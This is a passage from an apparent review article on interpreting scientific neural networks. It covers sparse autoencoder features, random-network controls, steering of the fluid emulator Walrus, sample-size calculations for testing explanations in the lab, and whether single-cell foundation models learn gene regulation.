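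Chorna and colleagues don't find this surprising, because training only weakly constrains the internal numbers. A potential could in principle store the energy in one number and fill the rest with unrelated facts about the structure. A feature that appears in one potential but not another may therefore still be real in the first.

Similarity between models can be just as uninformative. The group trained PET-MAD further, in four different ways, on 4,088 structures of a battery material. The four resulting potentials could reproduce one another's numbers, and the original's, almost perfectly. A potential with the same architecture trained from scratch on the battery material was noticeably different. The four agreed because they started from the same network, so finding a feature in all of them would be little better evidence than finding it in one.

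The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. On organic molecules, a MACE potential trained on materials could reproduce the numbers of one trained on organic molecules with an error of 0.02, but the error in the other direction was 0.36. Researchers who claim that two networks "represent the same thing" should therefore state which network's numbers can be recovered from the other's.

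### Features that change with the autoencoder

A further problem is that features from sparse autoencoders can change even when the network stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders of different sizes arrive at one correct list of features. Such a list would have to be unique and complete, and none of its features could be split into simpler ones.

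One study compared eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, and two trained on a newer model. The researchers moved features one at a time from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction of the activations, which showed that the smaller autoencoder had missed information. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already captured, and these worked only as replacements for existing features.

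A larger autoencoder isn't simply a more complete version of a smaller one, though. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Training favours few active features, so it pushes the larger autoencoder towards the nine combinations even though they contain no new information. When the group trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

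The same could easily happen in chemistry. In the chemical language model that Kenneth and colleagues studied, an amide activates separate features for C=O and C–N. A larger autoencoder might have a single amide feature instead, and either would make sense to a chemist. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A conclusion that holds at only one size may result from that choice.

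Averages over all features can also hide problems in the features that contribute most to the total activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models and found that these features were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Out of thousands of features, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and over 30% in some autoencoders. A researcher who checks a random sample of features will miss most of these.

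### Networks that have learned nothing

A useful control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, whose weights still have their random starting values. An autoencoder can find sensible features in such a copy, because its activations still depend on the input. In a graph neural network with random weights, for example, a nitrogen joined to two oxygens and a nitrogen joined to three carbons receive different messages, so their activations will usually differ too. A feature could therefore pick out nitro groups almost perfectly. It would describe the molecules correctly, but it would not be a result of training.

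This control randomises the network being explained, whereas Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder. A method can pass one control and fail the other. The difference between the trained network's score and its random copy's score is what matters, with autoencoders of the same size and the same search for matching concepts used for both. A nitro feature with an F1 score of 0.95 is unremarkable if the random copy also has one at 0.93.

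Attributions passed a control of this kind in tests by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, where networks with random weights gave results no better than chance. But a feature that appears in both the trained and the random network may still be useful, because training may have left it in place and taught later layers to use it. To find out, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the output.

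### Steering a model of fluids

Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations while it makes a prediction. If the output changes, the direction can influence the output, but the network may not normally use that direction. Suppose a network's output is *h₁* + *h₂*, where *h₁* and *h₂* are two internal signals, and *h₂* is zero for every real input. Setting *h₂* to 1 raises the output by 1, even though *h₂* contributes nothing to the network's predictions for real inputs.

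Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, tried steering on the flow emulator Walrus. They ran it on shear flows with 18 combinations of physical parameters that produced vortices and 10 that stayed smooth, recorded the activations *a* in the last block before the output stage, and subtracted the averages:

$$\Delta=\bar a_{\text{vortex}}-\bar a_{\text{smooth}},\qquad a\rightarrow a+\alpha\Delta$$

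They rescaled Δ to suit the size of the activations, and used *α* to set the strength and sign of the push.

Subtracting the direction from a flow with two prominent vortices gradually removed them as the strength rose from 0.3 to 1. Walrus predicts how the flow changes from one step to the next, so the subtraction could have removed the vortices merely by suppressing all change, which would leave the smooth starting state in place. The group therefore added the direction to a smooth flow. Strengths of about 0.1 to 0.4 produced slight rotation, and 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices.

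They found other directions in the same way. One came from flows that differed in how fast dye spreads. Adding that direction blurred the boundary between layers, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. Another came from simulations sampled at different frame rates, and it made vortices form earlier or later.

Directions from shear flow also worked in other systems after the group averaged them over all positions. In colliding gases, the vortex direction added rotation, mainly along shock fronts, where real vortices also tend to form. In a simulation of two reacting chemicals, which has no fluid vortices, the same direction turned drifting spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation.

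The evidence is weaker than it appears from the pictures, because the group judged the results by eye and reported no control with random directions of the same size. That control matters because a layer of fluid sliding past another is naturally unstable, and many small disturbances can grow into vortices. The researchers noticed that flows close to forming vortices needed only a small push, while flows further away needed a strong one that badly distorted the pressure and velocity. It is harder to attribute the removal of vortices, and the opposite effects of opposite pushes, to a random disturbance.

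Subtracting the direction with its spatial pattern intact swapped high and low pressure, although weakening a vortex should only flatten the pressure differences. The averaged direction gave more plausible results, but the vortices it produced were smaller and less well formed. Part of the original effect may therefore have come from imprinting a particular pattern on the flow rather than from a general concept of rotation. Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus simulates a consistent flow after steering or only makes its output look more like a flow with vortices.

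### Shifting vortices in time

*Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* measures its results numerically. Its test case is flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices from alternate sides at a regular rate. An emulator may predict the right vortices but gradually become early or late in its timing, and the aim was to correct this timing error without retraining the emulator.

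A regular oscillation needs two signals, just as a torsion angle needs a sine and a cosine. The researchers looked for pairs of features that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, and rotated each pair by an angle *φ*:

$$\begin{pmatrix}c_1'\\c_2'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A\cos\omega t\\A\sin\omega t\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A\cos(\omega t+\varphi)\\A\sin(\omega t+\varphi)\end{pmatrix}$$

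The rotation shifts the oscillation in time by *φ*/*ω* without changing its strength *A*, whereas multiplying a feature by a constant would change the strength but not the timing.

The emulator describes each point of the flow with 128 numbers, which the autoencoder rewrote as 1,024 features. For comparison, the researchers applied the same rotations to the principal components of the 128 numbers and to the numbers themselves. They also tried three standard ways of steering single features in the autoencoder. The table shows how much of the error in the velocity along the flow each method removed:

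| Method | Error removed, whole flow | Error removed, wake |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating pairs of autoencoder features | 26.1% | 35.0% |
| Rotating pairs of principal components | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Rotating pairs of the original numbers | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| Adding a constant to features | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Multiplying features by a constant | −118.6% | −81.4% |
| Fixing features at a constant value | −494.1% | −149.6% |

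A negative value means that the error grew. In the lower half, adding a constant had no effect, but rotating pairs of features from the same autoencoder changed the flow. Steering may therefore fail just because the push has the wrong form, and a researcher who tried only the constant might have concluded that the oscillating features don't matter.

The delay was artificial. The researchers shifted the emulator's own output by eight frames, about a third of a cycle, and adjusted the rotations to match the shifted output. Steering also corrected the error only partly. The typical error fell from about 115% of the typical size of the target velocities to 99%, while a prediction of zero velocity everywhere would score 100%.

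The researchers chose the settings on the same stretch of flow they used for the final scores, but this can't explain the autoencoder's lead, because its worst setting removed 21.3% of the error and the best setting for principal components removed 16.0%. Part of the lead could come from having more candidates, since 1,024 features give about 524,000 possible pairs and 128 components give about 8,000. An autoencoder trained on a random copy of the emulator would be a fairer comparison because it would have the same number of pairs. The study covers one type of flow and one time shift, so it's unclear how the method would do on turbulence, which has no single rhythm.

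### Two pictures of Walrus

Steering Walrus along one direction controls vortices. This seems to conflict with the results of Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, who found over a thousand features that correlated with enstrophy but none that followed it cleanly.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald examined a layer in the middle of the network, while Fear and colleagues steered the last block, where activations are close to the output. Steering there may be more like editing the predicted flow than changing the network's internal representation of it. The steering direction also includes every average difference between flows with and without vortices, including their pressure and how well the dye has mixed. A single direction can also be a sum of hundreds of autoencoder features, each active for only some positions or strengths of rotation. In that case, both results would be correct, and the untidiness would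 come from the autoencoder.

Researchers could test these possibilities by training an autoencoder on the last block and counting how many of its features are needed to reconstruct the vortex direction. If a few are enough, the middle layer was probably the wrong place to look. If hundreds are needed, and the same ones work in new flows, the autoencoder has probably split one continuous quantity across them.

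Another test would show whether Walrus normally uses the direction. One can run ordinary flows without steering, measure the activations' component along the direction, and check whether it tracks the calculated vorticity when time and kinetic energy are held fixed. One can then remove only that component and see whether predictions of existing vortices get worse by more than they do after removing a random direction that carries as much of the variation. If they don't, the vortex direction is like *h₂* in the example, where steering changes the output even though the network doesn't normally use it.

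## Testing explanations with new experiments and calculations

Steering an emulator changes its predicted flow but not any real fluid. Checking whether an explanation is true of nature requires a new measurement or a more reliable calculation.

### From an explanation to a prediction

An explanation becomes testable when it implies something about a case that was not in the training data. If an attribution credits a chlorine atom with a tenfold gain in potency, replacing the chlorine with hydrogen should lower the measured potency by about 1 log unit. A careful test has five steps:

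1. Write down the change, the expected outcome and the smallest effect that would count as a success.
2. Run the network on the altered molecule.
3. Choose a control, such as a change of similar size to a part that the explanation marks as unimportant.
4. Make the compounds and measure them side by side in one assay.
5. Compare the result with what the same number of measurements would have found without the explanation.

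Recording a prediction before testing it matters because a network can supply many to choose from. Lamens and Bajorath describe a method that swaps parts of a molecule until the predicted class changes. For one inhibitor of the enzyme VEGFR2, replacing a single group changed the predicted target to one of two other enzymes. A chemist could test the prediction for each new molecule, but the method typically produces many. A researcher who measured many of them and then chose which to report could nearly always show a success.

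The control matters because most changes to an optimised drug make it less active. A prediction that replacing a particular group will reduce activity is therefore weak unless activity falls further than it does after other changes.

Running the network on the altered molecule helps to interpret the result. Let *e* be the change that the explanation implies, *m* the change that the network predicts and *y* the measured change. Then

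$$e-y=(e-m)+(m-y)$$

The first bracket is the explanation's error about the network, and the second is the network's error about nature. They can cancel, as these invented changes in potency show:

| Explanation | Network | Measurement | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | The explanation fits both the network and nature |
| −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | The explanation misdescribes the network but happens to fit nature |
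| −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | The explanation fits the network, which is wrong about nature |
| −1.0 | 0 | 0 | The explanation is wrong about both, and the network is right |

A chemist who only measured the compounds would see two successes and two failures. But one success comes from an unfaithful explanation, and one failure comes from a faithful explanation that exposed a flaw in the network. Finding that flaw may be more useful than confirming another prediction.

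Even when all three numbers agree, the explanation for them can be wrong. Suppose a chemist thinks the chlorine fills a pocket in the target protein, when in fact it helps the compound enter cells. Removing the chlorine lowers the measured activity either way. To distinguish the two explanations, the chemist could measure binding to the isolated protein, or replace the chlorine with a group that is just as fat-soluble but the wrong shape for the pocket.

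Surprising predictions are the best ones to test, because a success is stronger evidence for an explanation when a false explanation would rarely have succeeded too. If a true explanation predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time and a false one does so 40% of the time, a success doubles the odds that the explanation is true. It multiplies those odds by 16 if a false explanation would succeed only 5% of the time.

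Lamens and Bajorath describe a network that proposed compounds for a protein, given the protein's sequence. It relied on similarity to its training data and on memorised compounds, rather than on having learned which parts of a sequence matter for binding. It reproduced known active compounds for proteins left out of its final training, but it still worked when the researchers scrambled much of each sequence, as long as about 50–60% of the original remained. It made no difference which parts they kept.

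A DFT calculation on an altered structure can test an explanation of a machine-learned potential, but testing a claim about nature requires a reference more accurate than DFT.

### A new class of antibiotics

The best-known laboratory case is the search for antibiotics by Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. They tested 39,312 compounds for antibiotic activity against *Staphylococcus aureus* and for toxicity to human cells. They then trained graph neural networks on the results to predict both properties for 12,076,365 compounds.

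The group searched each compound with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity for a "rationale", a substructure that is enough for the network to predict high activity. Compounds that share a rationale form a possible structural class. This turns an explanation of single predictions into a claim about untested molecules.

The group tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active compounds were more common in the classes derived from rationales. One class worked against bacterial strains resistant to the antibiotics methicillin and vancomycin, and bacteria did not readily become resistant to it. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with skin and thigh infections.

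These discoveries are real however the network made its predictions, but they are weaker evidence about the explanations. The search for rationales began with compounds that already had high predicted activity, so good predictions alone could produce some of the enrichment. Chemists could isolate the effect of the rationales by comparing compounds with the same predicted activity, half of them chosen by rationale and half at random. To test whether the substructure causes the activity, they would also need to alter the substructure while leaving the rest of the molecule unchanged.

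The rationales may have been valuable even if they didn't improve the hit rate. A chemist can't tell from a list of high-scoring molecules which ones belong together, but can use a shared substructure to choose a series of related compounds to make next. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend sparse autoencoders on similar grounds. Simpler methods are often better at detecting or steering a concept someone has already named, but sparse autoencoders can list candidate concepts that nobody thought to look for. Each candidate suggests a hypothesis that still needs its own test.

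### A coating for solar cells

A materials study shows how easily a good result can be mistaken for a test of an explanation. Oviedo and colleagues cite it as an example of using Shapley values in materials science. In *How machine learning can help select capping layers to suppress perovskite degradation*, Hartono, Thapa and colleagues (2020) coated films of a solar-cell material with 21 organic salts and aged them under harsh conditions. They then trained a model to use the properties of each film's coating to predict how long the film would last.

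Shapley values linked longer film life to coating molecules with few hydrogen-bond donors (hydrogens that can form hydrogen bonds) and a small polar surface. The best salt coating made the film last 4 ± 2 times as long as it did with no coating, and 1.3 ± 0.3 times as long as it did with the best coating then in use. Further measurements suggested that this coating works by changing the surface chemistry and slowing the loss of one of the film's components.

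The best salt was one of the 21 used to train the model, so its success doesn't test the explanation. With so few salts, it is also hard to separate the effects of properties that vary together. A new test would age salts from outside the original set side by side. These salts would be matched for size but have different numbers of hydrogen-bond donors. The test would also include salts that a chemist picked without seeing the Shapley values.

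### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose that each potency measurement has a random error of 0.5 log units. This figure is only illustrative, and values pooled from different assays can be noisier. The error of a difference between two compounds is then

$$\sigma_d=\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx0.71$$

To detect an average change Δ with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing it if it is real) at the 5% significance level, the number of pairs is approximately

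$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma_d}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

This gives about 4 pairs for a change of 1.0 log unit (a factor of ten) and about 44 for a change of 0.3 (a factor of two). Attributions often involve effects of the smaller size, so a laboratory that can make only a few new compounds should test the largest effects the explanation predicts.

Four pairs is a low estimate, because the formula uses a normal approximation and assumes that the size of the error is known. If researchers have to estimate the error from the same few pairs, they need six or seven. If they count only whether each change goes in the predicted direction, they need at least five, because four correct directions in a row would happen by chance one time in 16, or just over 6%.

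Repeated measurements can replace some of the compounds. Measuring each compound four times halves its error to 0.25, which cuts the number of pairs needed from 44 to 11. The number of measurements stays at 88, but the chemists have to make only 22 compounds instead of 88.

This saving shrinks if the true effect varies from one molecule to another, as it does for the hydroxyl group in 1-hexanol and 2-nitrophenol. If the true effect has a spread of 0.5 log units, the test needs 66 pairs with single measurements or 33 pairs with four repeats. Repeats reduce the noise in each pair, but only more pairs can show how general the effect is.

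Comparing hit rates takes even more compounds. If 10% of compounds chosen without an explanation are active, and 20% of those chosen with one are, detecting the difference takes about 200 compounds in each group. A search that tests 283 compounds in total could find an excellent drug and still miss a doubling of the hit rate.

### Features without gene regulation

Biologists can run such tests on a much larger scale, because they can switch genes off one at a time and measure the effect on thousands of others. Single-cell foundation models are networks trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells. Researchers hoped the internal workings of these models would reveal which genes control which others.

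The activity of two genes can rise and fall together without either gene controlling the other. If gene C switches on both A and B, a model can predict B from A accurately. An explanation that attributes the prediction to A would be true of the model, but switching off A would leave B unchanged.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of these models, Geneformer and scGPT. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one entry in databases of known biology. Kendiukhov also set 50 well-annotated Geneformer features to zero, one at a time. Predictions for genes matching a feature's annotation typically changed 2.4 times as much as predictions for other genes.

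The next test used real cells in which experimenters had reduced the activity of one gene. Of 100 such changes, 92 altered at least one Geneformer feature. But the altered features matched the genes that a transcription factor (a protein that switches other genes on or off) is known to control for only 3 of 48 factors, or 6%. The study's target was 30%.

One possible reason was that the autoencoder had been trained on only one type of cell. Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of tissues, and 5 of the 48 factors passed. None of them was among the original three, so they may have passed by chance. The test itself could partly explain the low pass rate, because only two or three features responded to a typical change and the database of known targets is incomplete. Even so, features that looked convincing by the usual standards showed little evidence of causal knowledge.

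Attention scores did no better. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used Geneformer's attention to predict which genes would change when another gene was suppressed. The layer for the main comparison was chosen in advance using separate data from brain tissue. The table gives the AUROC for two types of human cell:

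| Genes ranked by | K562 leukaemia cells | RPE1 retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with the suppressed gene | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| How much the gene normally varies | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The method in the last row doesn't use information about which gene the experimenters suppressed, so it produces the same ranking every time. It scores highest because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Combining three simple properties of each gene gave an AUROC of 0.895 in K562 cells, and adding attention didn't improve it. Without the simple baseline, an AUROC of 0.70 could have been mistaken for evidence that attention reveals gene regulation.

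Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, simulated 128 genes with a known control network, so they could check explanations against the right answer. They developed their analysis on one simulated type of cell and fixed it before examining a second. Attributions for the input that specifies the altered gene recovered some of that gene's direct targets, but only about as well as ranking genes by the model's predicted changes, so they added little to the predictions as a way of finding targets. Changes measured in the simulated cells, the equivalent of a new experiment, identified the targets much better.

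The group also imitated a realistic case in which a biologist knows the direct targets only among the six genes that respond most to each change. The attributions clearly beat randomly chosen targets, so a researcher who used only this easier control would have reported a success. However, they did not do significantly better on the true network than on rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of connections. The attributions had identified genes that respond strongly rather than those that the altered gene controls directly.

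The model's predictions tended to be better when more of the attribution went to the input that specifies the altered gene, with a rank correlation of 0.90, or 0.67 after allowing for simple properties of the predictions. Attributions can therefore help identify unreliable predictions even when they are a poor guide to gene regulation.

### Models that simple baselines can match

If a model had learned how genes control each other, it should predict the effects of new genetic changes better than a formula that contains no biology. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. One task was to predict what happens when experimenters activate two genes at once. The models trained on 100 single changes and 62 pairs, and the researchers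 tested them on 62 other pairs. The baseline just added the two separate effects:

$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_0$$

Here *y_A* and *y_B* are the gene activities after each single change, and *y₀* is the activity in untreated cells. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum. On single genes absent from the training data, none of the models consistently beat the average of the training results or a simple linear model. A linear model that had learned from similar experiments on another type of cell consistently did best.

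*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* disputes how far this result goes, attributing the poor results largely to the way benchmarks score predictions. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets using 24 measures, and found that the results depended heavily on what was scored. When they scored the predicted activity of all genes, the correlation exceeded 0.95 on most datasets, and perturbations with small effects looked easiest to predict because treated cells resemble untreated ones. Perturbations with large effects were easier to predict when they scored only the difference from untreated cells. PerturbNet was better than the other methods at identifying which genes change, but no method reliably predicted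 responses in new types of cell.

*Where Simple Baselines Fail* argues that the question is badly posed because benchmarks mix easy and hard cases. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations, leaving many cases where a better model could outperform them. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the question unsettled.

This dispute affects how far a model's accuracy supports an explanation of its predictions. If an average or a sum predicts as well as the network, the network's accuracy is no evidence that it has learned gene regulation, and an explanation method may have no learned regulation to find. Researchers who want to infer mechanisms from a network should therefore start with the cases that simple baselines get wrong.

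### Link uncertainty

Philosophers disagree about whether a poorly understood network can help us understand nature. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, limits understanding more than the model's opacity does. Scientists often use a computer model without knowing how every step of its code works, and they can still learn from it.

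One of her examples is an image classifier that recognises skin cancer. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to disease, so the link is strong. Another classifier was said to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Little independent evidence connects facial features to orientation, and the classifier could have used grooming or the style of the photograph instead. Only the first classifier can contribute much to understanding, although the two are about equally opaque.

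In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), Räz and Beisbart reply that whether Sullivan's claim holds depends on what "understanding" means. In a weak sense, such as grasping that appearance can indicate disease, the claim holds but isn't very significant. In the stronger sense of being able to explain why something happens, they argue that we also need to understand the network, because otherwise we know that the answer is in the network but can't state it.

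Florian Boge (2022) argues in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* that besides not knowing how a network learned, we may not know what it learned. A network could then make a discovery possible long before scientists have the concepts to explain it.

The two sides emphasise different parts of the equation for *e − y*. Sullivan is mostly concerned with how the network relates to nature, and her critics with whether we can tell what the network has learned. Laboratory tests can strengthen the link between the network and nature without making the network any clearer, as they did in the antibiotic search. But her critics have a point about choosing the tests. Unless we know what the skin-cancer classifier responds to, we can't tell whether the dermatologists' evidence concerns the same features. The classifier might be responding to the rulers that doctors place beside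 suspicious moles.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) are more pessimistic about explaining networks after training, because such explanations interpret the model and not the world. They cite networks that predict planetary orbits accurately without having learned Newtonian mechanics. Better explanation methods wouldn't help if the network hasn't learned the mechanism, so Posner and colleagues want networks that build their predictions from reusable mechanisms from the start.

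The single-cell results support their diagnosis but also suggest a simpler remedy. Training on observations of unaltered cells does little to teach a network to distinguish causes from correlations, whatever its design. Kendiukhov recommends including data from gene-altering experiments in the initial training. The linear model trained on such data succeeded, which suggests that the choice of data may matter at least as much as the architecture.
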